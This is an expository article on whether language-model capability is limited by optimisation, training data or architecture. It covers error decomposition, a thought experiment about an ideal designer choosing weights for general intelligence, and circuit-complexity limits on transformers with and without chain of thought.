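# Whether Model Capability Is Limited by Optimisation, Training Data or Architecture

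## What it means to be limited by optimisation, data or architecture

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The same network may translate Greek with one set of weights and produce noise with another. Training searches the possible sets of weights and selects one, and researchers disagree about how good that set is. Far better weights might exist for the same network, perhaps even ones that would give it general intelligence, and present methods might miss them because the search procedure or the examples that guide it are poor. Alternatively, training may already come close to the best that the network's structure permits, in which case further progress needs larger or different networks.

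### How a language model works

The weights sit inside an architecture, the fixed structure of layers and connections that determines how information moves through the network. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind of network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a table of weights, adds some more weights, puts every result through a fixed non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer. The architecture sets the sizes of the tables, and choosing the weights selects one function from the family that the architecture can compute.

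Almost every large language model is a transformer, an architecture that dates from 2017. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, every position collects information from earlier positions, and the weights determine which earlier positions matter to each one. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

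A forward pass is one such run from input to output, and it yields one token. The surrounding software picks the token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A model can therefore write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) and use them as input before it answers. This matters because a single pass can compute only a limited amount, whatever the weights.

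Training starts from random weights and tries to lower a number, the loss. For a language model, the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step downhill:

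new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from one random example, or in practice a small batch, so it does not have to go through the whole dataset before each step. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, long the usual choice, scales each weight's step using that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, computes the step for a whole table of weights together.

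In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of this process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, largely from web crawls and academic papers. A shorter stage, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and another 100 billion prepared the model for long documents. In post-training, the model first imitated worked examples of reasoning and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems, and training strengthened whatever had led to good answers. The process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost roughly $2.75 million.

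Leading developers work on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a transformer with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it with Muon on 33 trillion tokens. The company then trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and combined them by distillation, training one network to imitate the specialists' outputs.

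### Three gaps between a model and the best possible one

The standard way to divide up a model's error comes from statistical learning theory. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) splits the error that a perfect predictor would avoid into three parts. Approximation error is the part that remains with the best weights the architecture can hold. Estimation error arises because the training sample is finite, so the weights that fit it best are usually not the ones that do best on new cases. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best fit to the sample.

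Suppose a network sorts email into spam and not spam, and "error" is the share of new messages it gets wrong.

| Predictor | Error on new messages | Gap from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor of any kind | 2% | |
| Best weights in this architecture | 5% | 3 points: approximation error |
| Weights that best fit the training data | 9% | 4 points: estimation error |
| Weights that training reached | 10% | 1 point: optimisation error |

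The 2% error is unavoidable because some messages are ambiguous and nobody could sort them all correctly. A perfect optimiser would reduce this network's error by one point. Setting the weights directly, without training, could reduce it by five points, to 5%, the lowest error this architecture can reach. Language models also have a minimum loss, since nobody can predict text with certainty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 1.9 per token for one large collection of web text. The usual fitted laws add to this minimum one term for network size and one for the amount of data, but none for the optimiser.

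The repairs in the table affect one another. A larger architecture lowers approximation error but, on the classical account, raises estimation error, because the same data must be used to choose between more possible settings. Computing time also connects the gaps. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems where examples run out first from problems where time runs out first. When time runs out first, processing more examples may reduce error more than optimising carefully. They compared four gradient methods on simple problems with a single minimum and found that the stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the training loss but the best at reducing error on new cases within a fixed time. Leaving an optimisation gap may therefore be a sensible use of limited time. Developers of language models also accept a less efficient use of training compute, because a smaller network trained for longer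 takes less compute to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives roughly 20 training tokens per weight as the ratio that makes best use of training compute, and hundreds or thousands as the practice in recent production systems.

Applying the split to neural networks raises a deeper difficulty. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that one setting fits the training data best, but a large network may have many settings that fit equally well and behave differently on new cases. Suppose two optimisers both fit the spam data perfectly, but one ends at 6% error on new messages and the other at 12%. Jiao and colleagues measure optimisation error by the fit to the training data, so on their definition both optimisers have zero optimisation error. The whole difference would count as estimation error, even though the choice of optimiser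 caused it.

### What the split leaves out

Bottou and Bousquet also assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later face, which is often untrue. If the spam filter's training messages all came from one company's inboxes, the best weights for those inboxes might have an error rate of 7% on everybody else's mail, compared with 5% for the best weights for everybody's mail. Adding more messages from the same company would never remove that two-point gap. The data distribution (what the examples contain, and in what proportions) needs separate attention from the number of examples, since even trillions of tokens can include too little of the right data.

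The split also leaves out the choice of objective. It measures everything with one fixed loss, which for a language model in pretraining is the average surprisal of the next token. People want other things from the model, such as the ability to add. If one token in 100,000 is a digit in a long sum, and a network that cannot carry incurs two extra units of loss on each such digit, its average loss rises by 0.00002. The network could therefore be very near the lowest loss its architecture permits and still be unable to add.

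Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) use addition to make a related point in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. A network should learn the procedure for adding any two numbers, but training on a fixed objective does little to favour that procedure over a collection of shortcuts that work for the range of numbers in the data. They claim that more data will not fundamentally solve the problem, and that the learning process needs built-in preferences for the right sort of solution. They offer an argument but no experiment, and they raise the objection that engineers have a poor idea of which preferences to build in, so it might be better for the data to determine the solution. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes the objective directly, which is one reason pretraining loss is an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do.

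### Why there may be no single binding constraint

The binding constraint is the factor that would raise capability most if it alone were improved. For the spam filter, this looks like data, which could add four points. But the definition assumes that changing one factor doesn't change what the others do, which is doubtful for neural networks.

Limits of architecture and optimisation can be hard to separate. Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. In theory, recurrent networks can carry out any computation. But as Pascanu and colleagues point out, the gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. Gradient descent from a random start may therefore be unable to find some functions that the network could compute. The transformer is a change of architecture, but part of what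 it improved was optimisation, because it gives the gradient shorter paths.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a recent case in which it means little to ask whether the obstacle was the architecture or the optimiser. An earlier design had widened the residual connections, with promising results, but DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked. It kept the wider connections and restricted the matrices that mix them to non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to one, which stops the signal from growing as it passes through the stack.

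Data and optimiser also interact. The loss depends on both the weights and the data, so changing the data changes the surface the optimiser descends. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, two digits at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network was accurate only on the last pair by the end of training. With Shampoo, an optimiser that takes some account of how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Someone who had tried only Adam would have blamed the failure entirely on the order of the data. This is a toy experiment, but *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that language models also end up with different weights and different patterns of internal activity when pretrained with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) than with Muon.

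To quantify such interactions, Gundlach and colleagues separately measured the computation saved by several improvements, including the move from the LSTM, a popular recurrent network, to an early transformer. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in computation from the LSTM to the complete modern model, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. They hypothesise that parts develop to suit one another, much as a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. On that view, which factor limits capability depends on the particular architecture, optimiser, dataset and budget, and may change once someone improves that factor.

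### Measuring an improvement in units of compute

The figures 21.7 and 7.9 are compute-equivalent gains, a measure for comparing different kinds of improvement. If method A reaches a given performance with computation C, and method B reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of B over A. For example, if f(C) = 4, B needs 2.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to match what A achieves with 10²².

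The gain is a function because it can depend on scale. In small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found AdamW 1.67 times as efficient as SGD, with little sign that the ratio changed with more compute, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. A multiplier measured in a small experiment can therefore understate an idea's gain in a large run.

The gain is undefined if method A levels off before it reaches the performance of B, because no amount of computation will bring it there. The measure therefore can't assign a multiplier, even a large one, to an ability that old methods never acquire. Most published gains are also measured by loss, so they have the same problem with addition.

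### Expressible, learnable and generally intelligent

A behaviour is expressible in an architecture if some setting of the weights produces it. It is learnable if a specified training procedure finds such a setting from specified data. Pascanu and colleagues make the same distinction between "realizable" and "reachable" functions. Architecture and size limit which functions are realizable, and the optimiser, the data and the rest of the training procedure further limit which of those are reachable.

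Expressibility is informative only when the network's size is fixed. Classical theorems, which Jiao and colleagues review, establish that even a shallow network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if it is wide enough. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) uses neural compilation, which translates an ordinary algorithm directly into weights without training. If the resulting network runs the algorithm, then a network of that size can express it, even if gradient descent never finds those weights.

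Claims that something is not learnable are harder to establish, because a failed training run is evidence only against the procedure and data used. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work in which SGD, long considered inherently worse than Adam for transformers, performed almost as well with better settings. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might also improve their LSTMs.

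General intelligence has no agreed definition. Here it means the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do, at about their level, including on problems unlike any in the training data. Physical skills do not count. A model may use as many forward passes and as long a chain of thought as the task reasonably requires, just as a person may use paper. This standard is demanding and vague at the edges, but it is enough to separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether any setting of, say, 32 billion weights in a transformer would meet it, and whether gradient descent on data that people could actually collect would find such a setting.

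## An ideal designer who chooses the weights

Suppose a designer could set every weight in a network to any value, without training it or having to explain how anyone could have found those values. Would any choice of weights make the network generally intelligent? Only the network's architecture and size could prevent this, because the designer needs neither an optimiser nor training data.

AI safety researchers discussed a version of this question in early 2020, in terms of deep reinforcement learning. In that field, a policy network receives observations, such as the picture on a game screen, and picks actions, some of which earn a reward. The network they imagined also had a recurrent state, a list of numbers that serves as memory from one step to the next. They asked whether any weights could make such an agent robustly at least as capable as a person, and whether it would take a billion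 parameters, a trillion or more for there to be an even chance that such weights exist. The real agents of the time had much narrower skills. In March of that year, DeepMind (2020) announced that Agent57 had finally beaten the human level on the hardest Atari games in a standard set as well as the easiest. Agents published in 2019 had still struggled with the same games as agents published in 2012.

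The odds in an "even bet" measure somebody's uncertainty, since the weights either exist or they don't. These odds should rise with the size of the network, because a larger network can usually copy a smaller one exactly if the designer sets the extra weights to zero so that the extra parts contribute nothing.

### The case for such weights

People have examined almost none of the possible weight settings, which is one argument that better ones exist, but it doesn't establish this on its own. A network with 32 billion weights, each a 16-bit number, has 2 to the power of 512 billion settings, a figure about 154 billion digits long. A training run that makes a million updates passes through a million of them. Many of the settings are duplicates, however, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged.

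A better argument is that very short programs can do a great deal. The usual example is the busy beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with a small table of rules and an unlimited tape. The problem is to find the longest run, in steps, of any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the number of n-state machines as (4n + 1)²ⁿ. For five states that is 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, so any one of them can be identified with 44 bits, less than six letters of ordinary computer text take up. The longest run for four states is 107 steps. For five states it is 47,176,870, as *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* reports.

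Seeing 44 bits produce such elaborate behaviour makes it easier to believe that 512 billion bits might produce something remarkable, and that a generally intelligent program is short. It isn't evidence that such a program is short, because a busy beaver wins only by running for a long time, which is useless, and nobody knows the length of the shortest generally intelligent program.

Suppose, though, that some program for general intelligence exists. This is hard to deny if the brain works by ordinary physical processes, which a computer could in principle simulate. A transformer that can read and write an unlimited outside memory can run any program, as can much simpler networks, so some setting of the weights would run this one. The designer could also store the program's text in the weights and have the network type it into a computer. A program of 100 million characters would occupy less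 than 0.2% of the 512 billion bits. Both arguments ignore how long the program takes to run and whether its achievements should count as the network's.

### The objection from foresight

The main argument for "no" is that current architectures lack two abilities that people have, foresight and analysis by synthesis. Foresight means simulating the results of possible actions and choosing an action based on those results. Analysis by synthesis means interpreting an input by searching for the generative model (a model that can produce such inputs) that fits it best. A system with neither ability would respond to each situation with something like instinct, however finely tuned.

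Steven Byrnes develops this objection at length in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety and the brain's algorithms. He published the essay with "very low confidence", and in 2023 he added a warning that readers should not assume he still agreed with most of it.

His example of analysis by synthesis is recognising handwritten digits. A conventional network turns the pixels directly into a probability for each digit. Analysis by synthesis instead uses ten generative models, one for each digit, and checks how well each one accounts for the new picture. He suggests that the brain has an enormous collection of such models and can combine them, so that "purple" and "jar" together make a purple jar. Searching for longer can give a better result, as when someone stares at a picture of a camouflaged animal for a minute and suddenly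 sees it. Searching also avoids a difficulty with learning answers directly. It is fairly easy to learn what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation, but extremely hard to learn a rule that immediately gives the first step of a proof for any theorem, so a person tries out possible steps instead. Planning uses nearly the same machinery, since a plan is a simulated course of events that ends with the goal.

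Byrnes feels that all this is essential to general intelligence, but he acknowledges that he may be anthropomorphising. He conjectures that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to approximate such a search, with one layer doing perhaps one step of it. He expects three problems with this approximation. The search must stop early because GPT-3 has only 96 layers, the approximation may break down on unfamiliar inputs, and gradient descent needs too many examples to work a new concept into the weights.

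Most of this concerns training, which the ideal designer doesn't need, because the designer can pick weights that carry out the search properly without any examples. The limit on layers applies to the designer too, but only within a single forward pass. A recurrent network can continue the search on the next step, and a language model can continue it in a chain of thought. Byrnes wrote before developers trained models to produce long chains of thought.

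Writing things down doesn't remove the limit completely, because on each pass the network has to use some of its layers to work out again what its notes mean. If recovering an idea takes 30 of 96 layers, 66 are left to build on it. That may be plenty for a short proof but too few for an invention that rests on hundreds of insights, each of which depends on earlier ones, unless the network can make its notes so clear that later passes recover the ideas in few layers.

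Another argument concerns efficiency. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, chooses moves with the help of a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Engineers programmed this search instead of having the network discover it. A recurrent network could in theory emulate the same search, but Byrnes guesses that it might run a million times slower, because parallel hardware would be emulating a serial computer that was itself emulating a parallel algorithm. After criticism, he stopped making this claim about neural networks in general, but he still held that any particular architecture can do some kinds of computation only extremely inefficiently.

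The criticism was largely justified. TreeQN, a network that builds a small search tree out of ordinary network operations, is slowed by far less than a factor of a million. Game-playing programs may also need less search than their reputation suggests. When DeepMind researchers varied the planning in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, they found in 2020 that looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go on a small board. But MuZero was still looking ahead, and TreeQN has a tree because its designers put one there. TreeQN is evidence that engineers can add look-ahead to a network with little extra computation, but not that it can be found among the weights of a standard network.

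A more basic reply is that people are also inefficient at many computations. Multiplying two small matrices in your head is far harder than recognising a dog, although it involves much less arithmetic, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. Inefficiency at some kinds of computation is evidence against general intelligence only if intelligence depends on them.

The remaining objection is about how many steps the agent may take. Suppose an agent has five possible actions at each step and wants to compare every sequence of four. It must simulate 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 actions. If one forward pass can simulate one action, there can be weights that let an agent plan this way when it gets 1,000 passes before each move. An agent with only one pass has to fit all 780 simulations into it or rely on a good guess. The architecture is the same in both cases, so it makes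 little sense to say that it has or lacks foresight without specifying the number of passes.

### Why a lookup table fails

The purest case of acting on instinct is a lookup table, which lists a response for every possible input. For any finite set of tasks and situations, a complete table of good responses would perform as well as a person without any foresight. This is a problem for anyone who thinks foresight is strictly necessary for human-level performance, and equally for anyone who relies on the table to argue that human-level weights obviously exist.

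In practice no table would be big enough. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs in just ten positions is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

The 32-billion-weight network has about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. Ten tokens are shorter than an ordinary sentence, but storing a table with just one bit for each ten-token input would take about 2 × 10³⁵ such networks, or 10⁴⁷ bits. The Earth has only around 10⁵⁰ atoms.

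Almost all of those inputs are gibberish, and the designer could leave them out, but there would still be far too many plausible texts to store an answer for each. Gundlach and colleagues put the minimum loss for one collection of web text at about 1.9 per token, which means that even a perfect predictor faces the equivalent of e¹·⁹, or 6.7, equally likely choices for each token. On that figure there are roughly 10⁸² plausible texts of 100 tokens. If each of the 32 billion weights stored one answer, a single token, and nothing else were needed to look it up, the weights could cover every plausible text only up to a length of about 13 tokens.

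A network that responds sensibly to a page of text must therefore work out most of its responses from rules that each cover many inputs. For example, there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, but the addition method that children learn at school handles all of them and fits on a page. Anyone who says that good weights exist for a network of realistic size is claiming that general intelligence can be compressed to that size.

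The table also shows how a designer who knows the questions could cheat. For any exam of moderate length, some setting of the weights contains exactly the right answers. The claim worth arguing about is that one setting does well on problems that other people choose after the designer has finished.

### Weights that start or run another program

Suppose next that all the network can do is go to the nearest computer, type in a program for general intelligence and start it. This technically meets the question's terms, because a system that began with the network soon does the intellectual work of skilled people. But the network is only storing the program, which a memory stick could do just as well.

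Forbidding programs altogether would be too strict, because people write software to solve problems, and a network that wrote a different program for each new problem would be showing real ability. But if the network sends every problem to the same capable system, the results show that system's ability, just as phoning an expert for every answer shows the expert's. A reasonable rule would let the network use a calculator or a compiler, and write its own programs, but not start anything that would pass the test without the network's help.

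In a related case, the network executes the program step by step from an external memory. On each forward pass, it reads one symbol, looks up the rule, writes a symbol and moves to the next position. A tiny network is enough because the weights need to hold only a small table of rules. The system may have both foresight and analysis by synthesis, because the program can contain them, but the network contributes little beyond executing the program.

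This case is too slow to count, even if we credit the network with the program's answers. If the program needs 10¹² elementary operations to answer a question, and the network does one operation per pass and 100 passes per second, the answer arrives after 317 years. The argument that a transformer with outside memory can run any program proves that weights exist for such an agent, but it does not show whether any weights of the same size would answer within an hour.

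### Conditions that the question must fix

These cases give opposite answers because each depends on something the question left unspecified. The table below lists the main omissions and one possible way to fill each.

| Condition | Why the answer depends on it | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | With enough weights, even a lookup table works | 32 billion |
| Numerical precision | A weight with unlimited digits could hold a whole library | 16 bits per weight |
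| Context length | It limits how much the network can take into account at once | 100,000 tokens |
| Number of steps | Planning by simulation takes many passes | 1 million tokens per problem |
| Outside memory and tools | Unlimited memory lets a tiny network run any program | A notes file of fixed size, a calculator and a compiler, no other AI |
| Learning after deployment | Skilled work often needs ideas that arose after training | Weights stay fixed; notes may change |

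How much information the designer can store in the weights depends on their precision as well as their number. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values. If weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits, the designer could write the text of every book into the digits of one weight, so the number of parameters would not limit how much the model could store.

Outside memory matters because a network's internal memory is small. A recurrent state of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 20 kilobytes, or about ten pages of text. An agent with no other storage can't keep track of a long project, whatever its weights.

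The foresight essay's worry about new concepts also applies to learning after deployment. Byrnes was sure that a model could make quick and flexible use of an idea explained in its input, but he doubted that this would carry it more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts common in its training data, because the idea never enters the weights. His example is quantum capacitance, a physics concept that a student can grasp from one or two good explanations and then build on for years. An ideal designer might choose weights that make the network take excellent notes and consult them well, so that it could go on learning with its weights fixed. It is uncertain whether notes can replace years of practice. If the weights may change instead, the designer needs a rule for changing them, which brings an optimiser back into a thought experiment that was supposed to leave it out.

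Once all six conditions and the test itself are fixed, the question has a definite answer because the number of possible weight settings is finite, but nobody can find it by trying them all. The arguments for "yes" also don't establish a parameter count for the even bet. That would require an estimate of how compactly general intelligence can be written down, and the usual evidence for that comes from the human brain. If the limits on memory, time and parameters are generous, "yes" is hard to dispute but has little bearing on real models, whereas under the choices in the table it is a substantial claim that might be false.

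### Why existence does not mean that training can succeed

For every possible lottery draw, some setting of a language model's weights would make it print those numbers, so some setting would make it print next week's winning numbers. No optimiser will find that setting this week, because no training data contains the result. The ideal designer is assumed to have all such knowledge already, but a real training run must extract it from examples. A proof that good weights exist therefore does not show whether people could collect data that would identify them.

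The search may fail even when the data contains what is needed. In principle, somebody in the 1980s could have produced a generally intelligent program by connecting a random number generator to a compiler, if there is such a program that would have run on the computers of the time. If the program were a million bits long, each attempt would have had one chance in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ of producing it.

Gradient descent does far better than random guessing, but only where partial progress lowers the loss. In *kh's shortform*, a series of brief online notes, kh pictures the loss as a landscape with two craters whose deepest points look the same from close by. A long valley runs down into one crater, so water that falls over a huge area ends up there, while the other collects only what falls inside its rim. The crater with the valley represents a solution that training can assemble in stages, because a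 simple first part lowers the loss by itself and the next part lowers it further. Similarly, a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but a hundred tries are enough if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The ideal designer can open the lock with or without the clicks, so the thought experiment treats the two cases as equally easy.

Reinforcement learning provides a case in which better weights existed but training did not find them. *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe* reports that larger networks have generally not made better agents, and that MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, did worse on some tasks as its network grew. Since a larger network can normally reproduce what a smaller one does, its best weights can't be worse, so the decline must have come from training. It is doubtful how far this applies to language models, because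 they have usually improved with size. The same source notes that agents trained on recorded expert play also improve with size, and suggests that such systems avoid a central problem of ordinary reinforcement learning, how to balance trying new actions against repeating ones that have already worked.

People who expect general intelligence from larger networks are therefore assuming that training will find good weights, as well as that such weights exist. The essayist gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes the view as holding that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit more computation have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Byrnes objects that the assumption about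 training doesn't follow from this success. Some general methods may still fail at some problems however much computation they get.

Training experience matters as well as scale. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* assumes that future networks will be powerful enough to approximate a very wide range of functions, and that their training environments will mostly determine which functions they learn. If so, two copies of the same network could have the same ideal weights but very different abilities, because one trained on tasks that rewarded general reasoning and the other on tasks that shortcuts could solve.

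## What a transformer can compute with any weights

Theorems about transformers can establish which problems an ideal designer, free to choose every weight, could solve and which no choice of weights would solve. Some imply that a transformer can compute anything a computer can, and others that it can't keep track of a ball under one of five shuffled cups. These results are compatible because the theorems make different assumptions about whether the network, its numerical precision, or the text it may write before answering can grow with the length of the input.

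### Universal approximation

The classical approximation theorems have a counterpart for transformers. In 2020 Yun and colleagues proved that sufficiently large transformers can approximate arbitrary functions from one sequence to another, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) recounts. Like the classical theorems, this result doesn't hold for a network of fixed size. For example, a yes-or-no function of 39 bits, which is less than five letters of ordinary computer text, has 2³⁹ possible inputs, so a full list of its answers takes about 550 billion bits. The 32-billion-weight network has only 512 billion bits, so it can't express every such function.

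Most of the functions that a transformer of a given size can't compute have no pattern and no practical use. But universal approximation doesn't identify which useful functions a network of that size can compute, so it is of little help to the designer.

### The limit on one forward pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the central negative result: a transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, whatever its weights. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed while the input can grow to any length n, and that the network stores each value in a number of bits proportional to log n. That is about enough bits to write down a position in the text, since 20 bits can point to any of a million tokens.

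TC⁰ contains the problems that wide, shallow circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and compares the number of yeses with a fixed threshold. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, such as n³ for an input of length n, but the depth, the longest chain of gates between input and answer, must stay the same for every length. Enough processors working in parallel can therefore solve a problem in TC⁰ in a fixed number of steps, however long the input is.

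Transformers fit this description because they work on all positions at once and have a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline the usual proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A small block of gates can imitate each operation in a layer, and joining the blocks for all the layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The circuit needs threshold gates because attention averages over many positions. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to arithmetic far more precise than anyone could use in practice.

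TC⁰ includes some nontrivial problems, such as multiplying together a long list of whole numbers. Nobody has proved that any problem with a polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input length) lies outside TC⁰. The impossibility results therefore rest on an unproved assumption, that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹. In NC¹ circuits, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input lets the circuit be a few gates deeper. Most specialists believe that NC¹ is larger.

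### Following five cups

The standard example of a problem in NC¹ but probably not in TC⁰ is a shell game. A ball lies under one of five identical cups, and the task is to work out where it ends up from a written list of swaps. If the ball starts in place 1 and the swaps are 1–3, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–5, it moves to 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and returns to 1. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have finished in place 3.

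This is hard because order matters. A network can tell whether a light switch has changed position by counting all the flips at once and checking whether the total is odd, but no such count gives the position of the ball. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found the same structure in code that swaps the values of variables, and in chess games whose notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

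The obvious method takes one step per swap, and each step depends on the one before. A parallel method is faster. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so any two consecutive swaps can be merged into one rearrangement, then pairs of those rearrangements can be merged, and so on. This reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds, and a million swaps in 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers has too few for a long enough list. Merging more items at once doesn't help much, because a table for combining ten rearrangements would need 120¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰.

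So the obvious methods fail, and a theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 makes it unlikely that a cleverer one exists. The theorem, which *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) restates, implies that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A fixed-depth shortcut for the cups would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. A shortcut does exist for four cups, because rearrangements of four objects break down into a few stages of counting, much like the light switch.

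If a transformer uses a fixed number of bits however long the text, we can prove that it can't solve the five-cup problem without relying on a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta place such transformers in AC⁰, a class with only "and", "or" and "not" gates, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that the five-cup problem lies outside AC⁰. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, but theorists usually prefer the logarithmic version, partly because the fixed-bit version can't average evenly over a long enough text.

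The difficulty disappears if the network can write down the ball's place after every swap. Each forward pass then needs only the last place written and the next swap in the list. With five places and ten possible swaps, there are 50 cases, however long the list is. A thousand swaps take about a thousand passes. The steps still depend on each other, but the network now does one per token instead of fitting them all into a single pass.

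### What chain of thought adds

How much such writing helps depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) provides most of the results in the table below. Later papers tightened the result in the second row, and the last row comes from a 2019 proof.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Example with n = 1,000 | What suitable weights can solve |
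|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any power of n | 1 million for n² | Exactly the problems with polynomial-time algorithms |
| Unlimited | No maximum | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

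The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. Each attention head attends only to the best-matching positions and averages over them, and the normalisation between layers is a little more flexible than usual. The table also doesn't show whether a computation is practical. A polynomial number of steps may be n¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ forward passes for a 1,000-token input.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that there is no point beyond which extra chain-of-thought steps stop helping. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, some problems can be solved with about r(n)¹·⁰¹ steps but not with r(n). The same is true for any exponent above one.

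The proof starts from the fact that Turing machines and transformers with chain of thought can simulate each other with a moderate increase in steps. Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, so the same must be true of transformers with more steps. But because simulation takes extra steps, this argument only shows that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. Le and colleagues add filler symbols to the input to show that a smaller increase is enough. A padded problem is longer but no harder, so it needs fewer steps relative to its length. If one small increase in steps did not let transformers solve more problems, padding would show that the next small increase did not either, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the t⁹ result.

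This theorem doesn't assume that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, so there are certainly polynomial-time problems that a fixed transformer can't solve with any weights, either in one pass or with a chain of thought proportional in length to the input. But the problems such proofs produce are artificial, and the theorem doesn't settle whether the cups problem is also unsolvable under these limits.

### Adding depth instead of text

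A network can also gain steps by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) constructed a looped transformer that follows the cups through any number of swaps, n, by running a block of eight layers log₂ n times and then nine more layers. For 1,024 swaps, it performs 89 layers of computation with the weights of only 17. Loops have an advantage over text here because a number of loops proportional to log n solves the problem, while the same number of written steps leaves the transformer in TC⁰. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations.

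The same construction applies to an ordinary transformer, whose layers need not share weights. For an input of length n, 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, a 32-layer transformer can follow about 64 swaps in one pass, and an 80-layer transformer about 262,000.

These are guaranteed minimums, and the best weights may do better. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with six to 24 layers on a closely related task with five objects. According to the line they fitted, 24 layers were enough for sequences of about 300 rearrangements at 95% accuracy, whereas the formula guarantees only 16 rearrangements. Widening the network helped far less than adding layers. At six layers, increasing the width from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven rearrangements.

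Looping also solves some harder problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. But the construction for that problem uses n³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. A logarithmic number of loops is probably too few for some polynomial-time problems, including solving systems of linear equations exactly.

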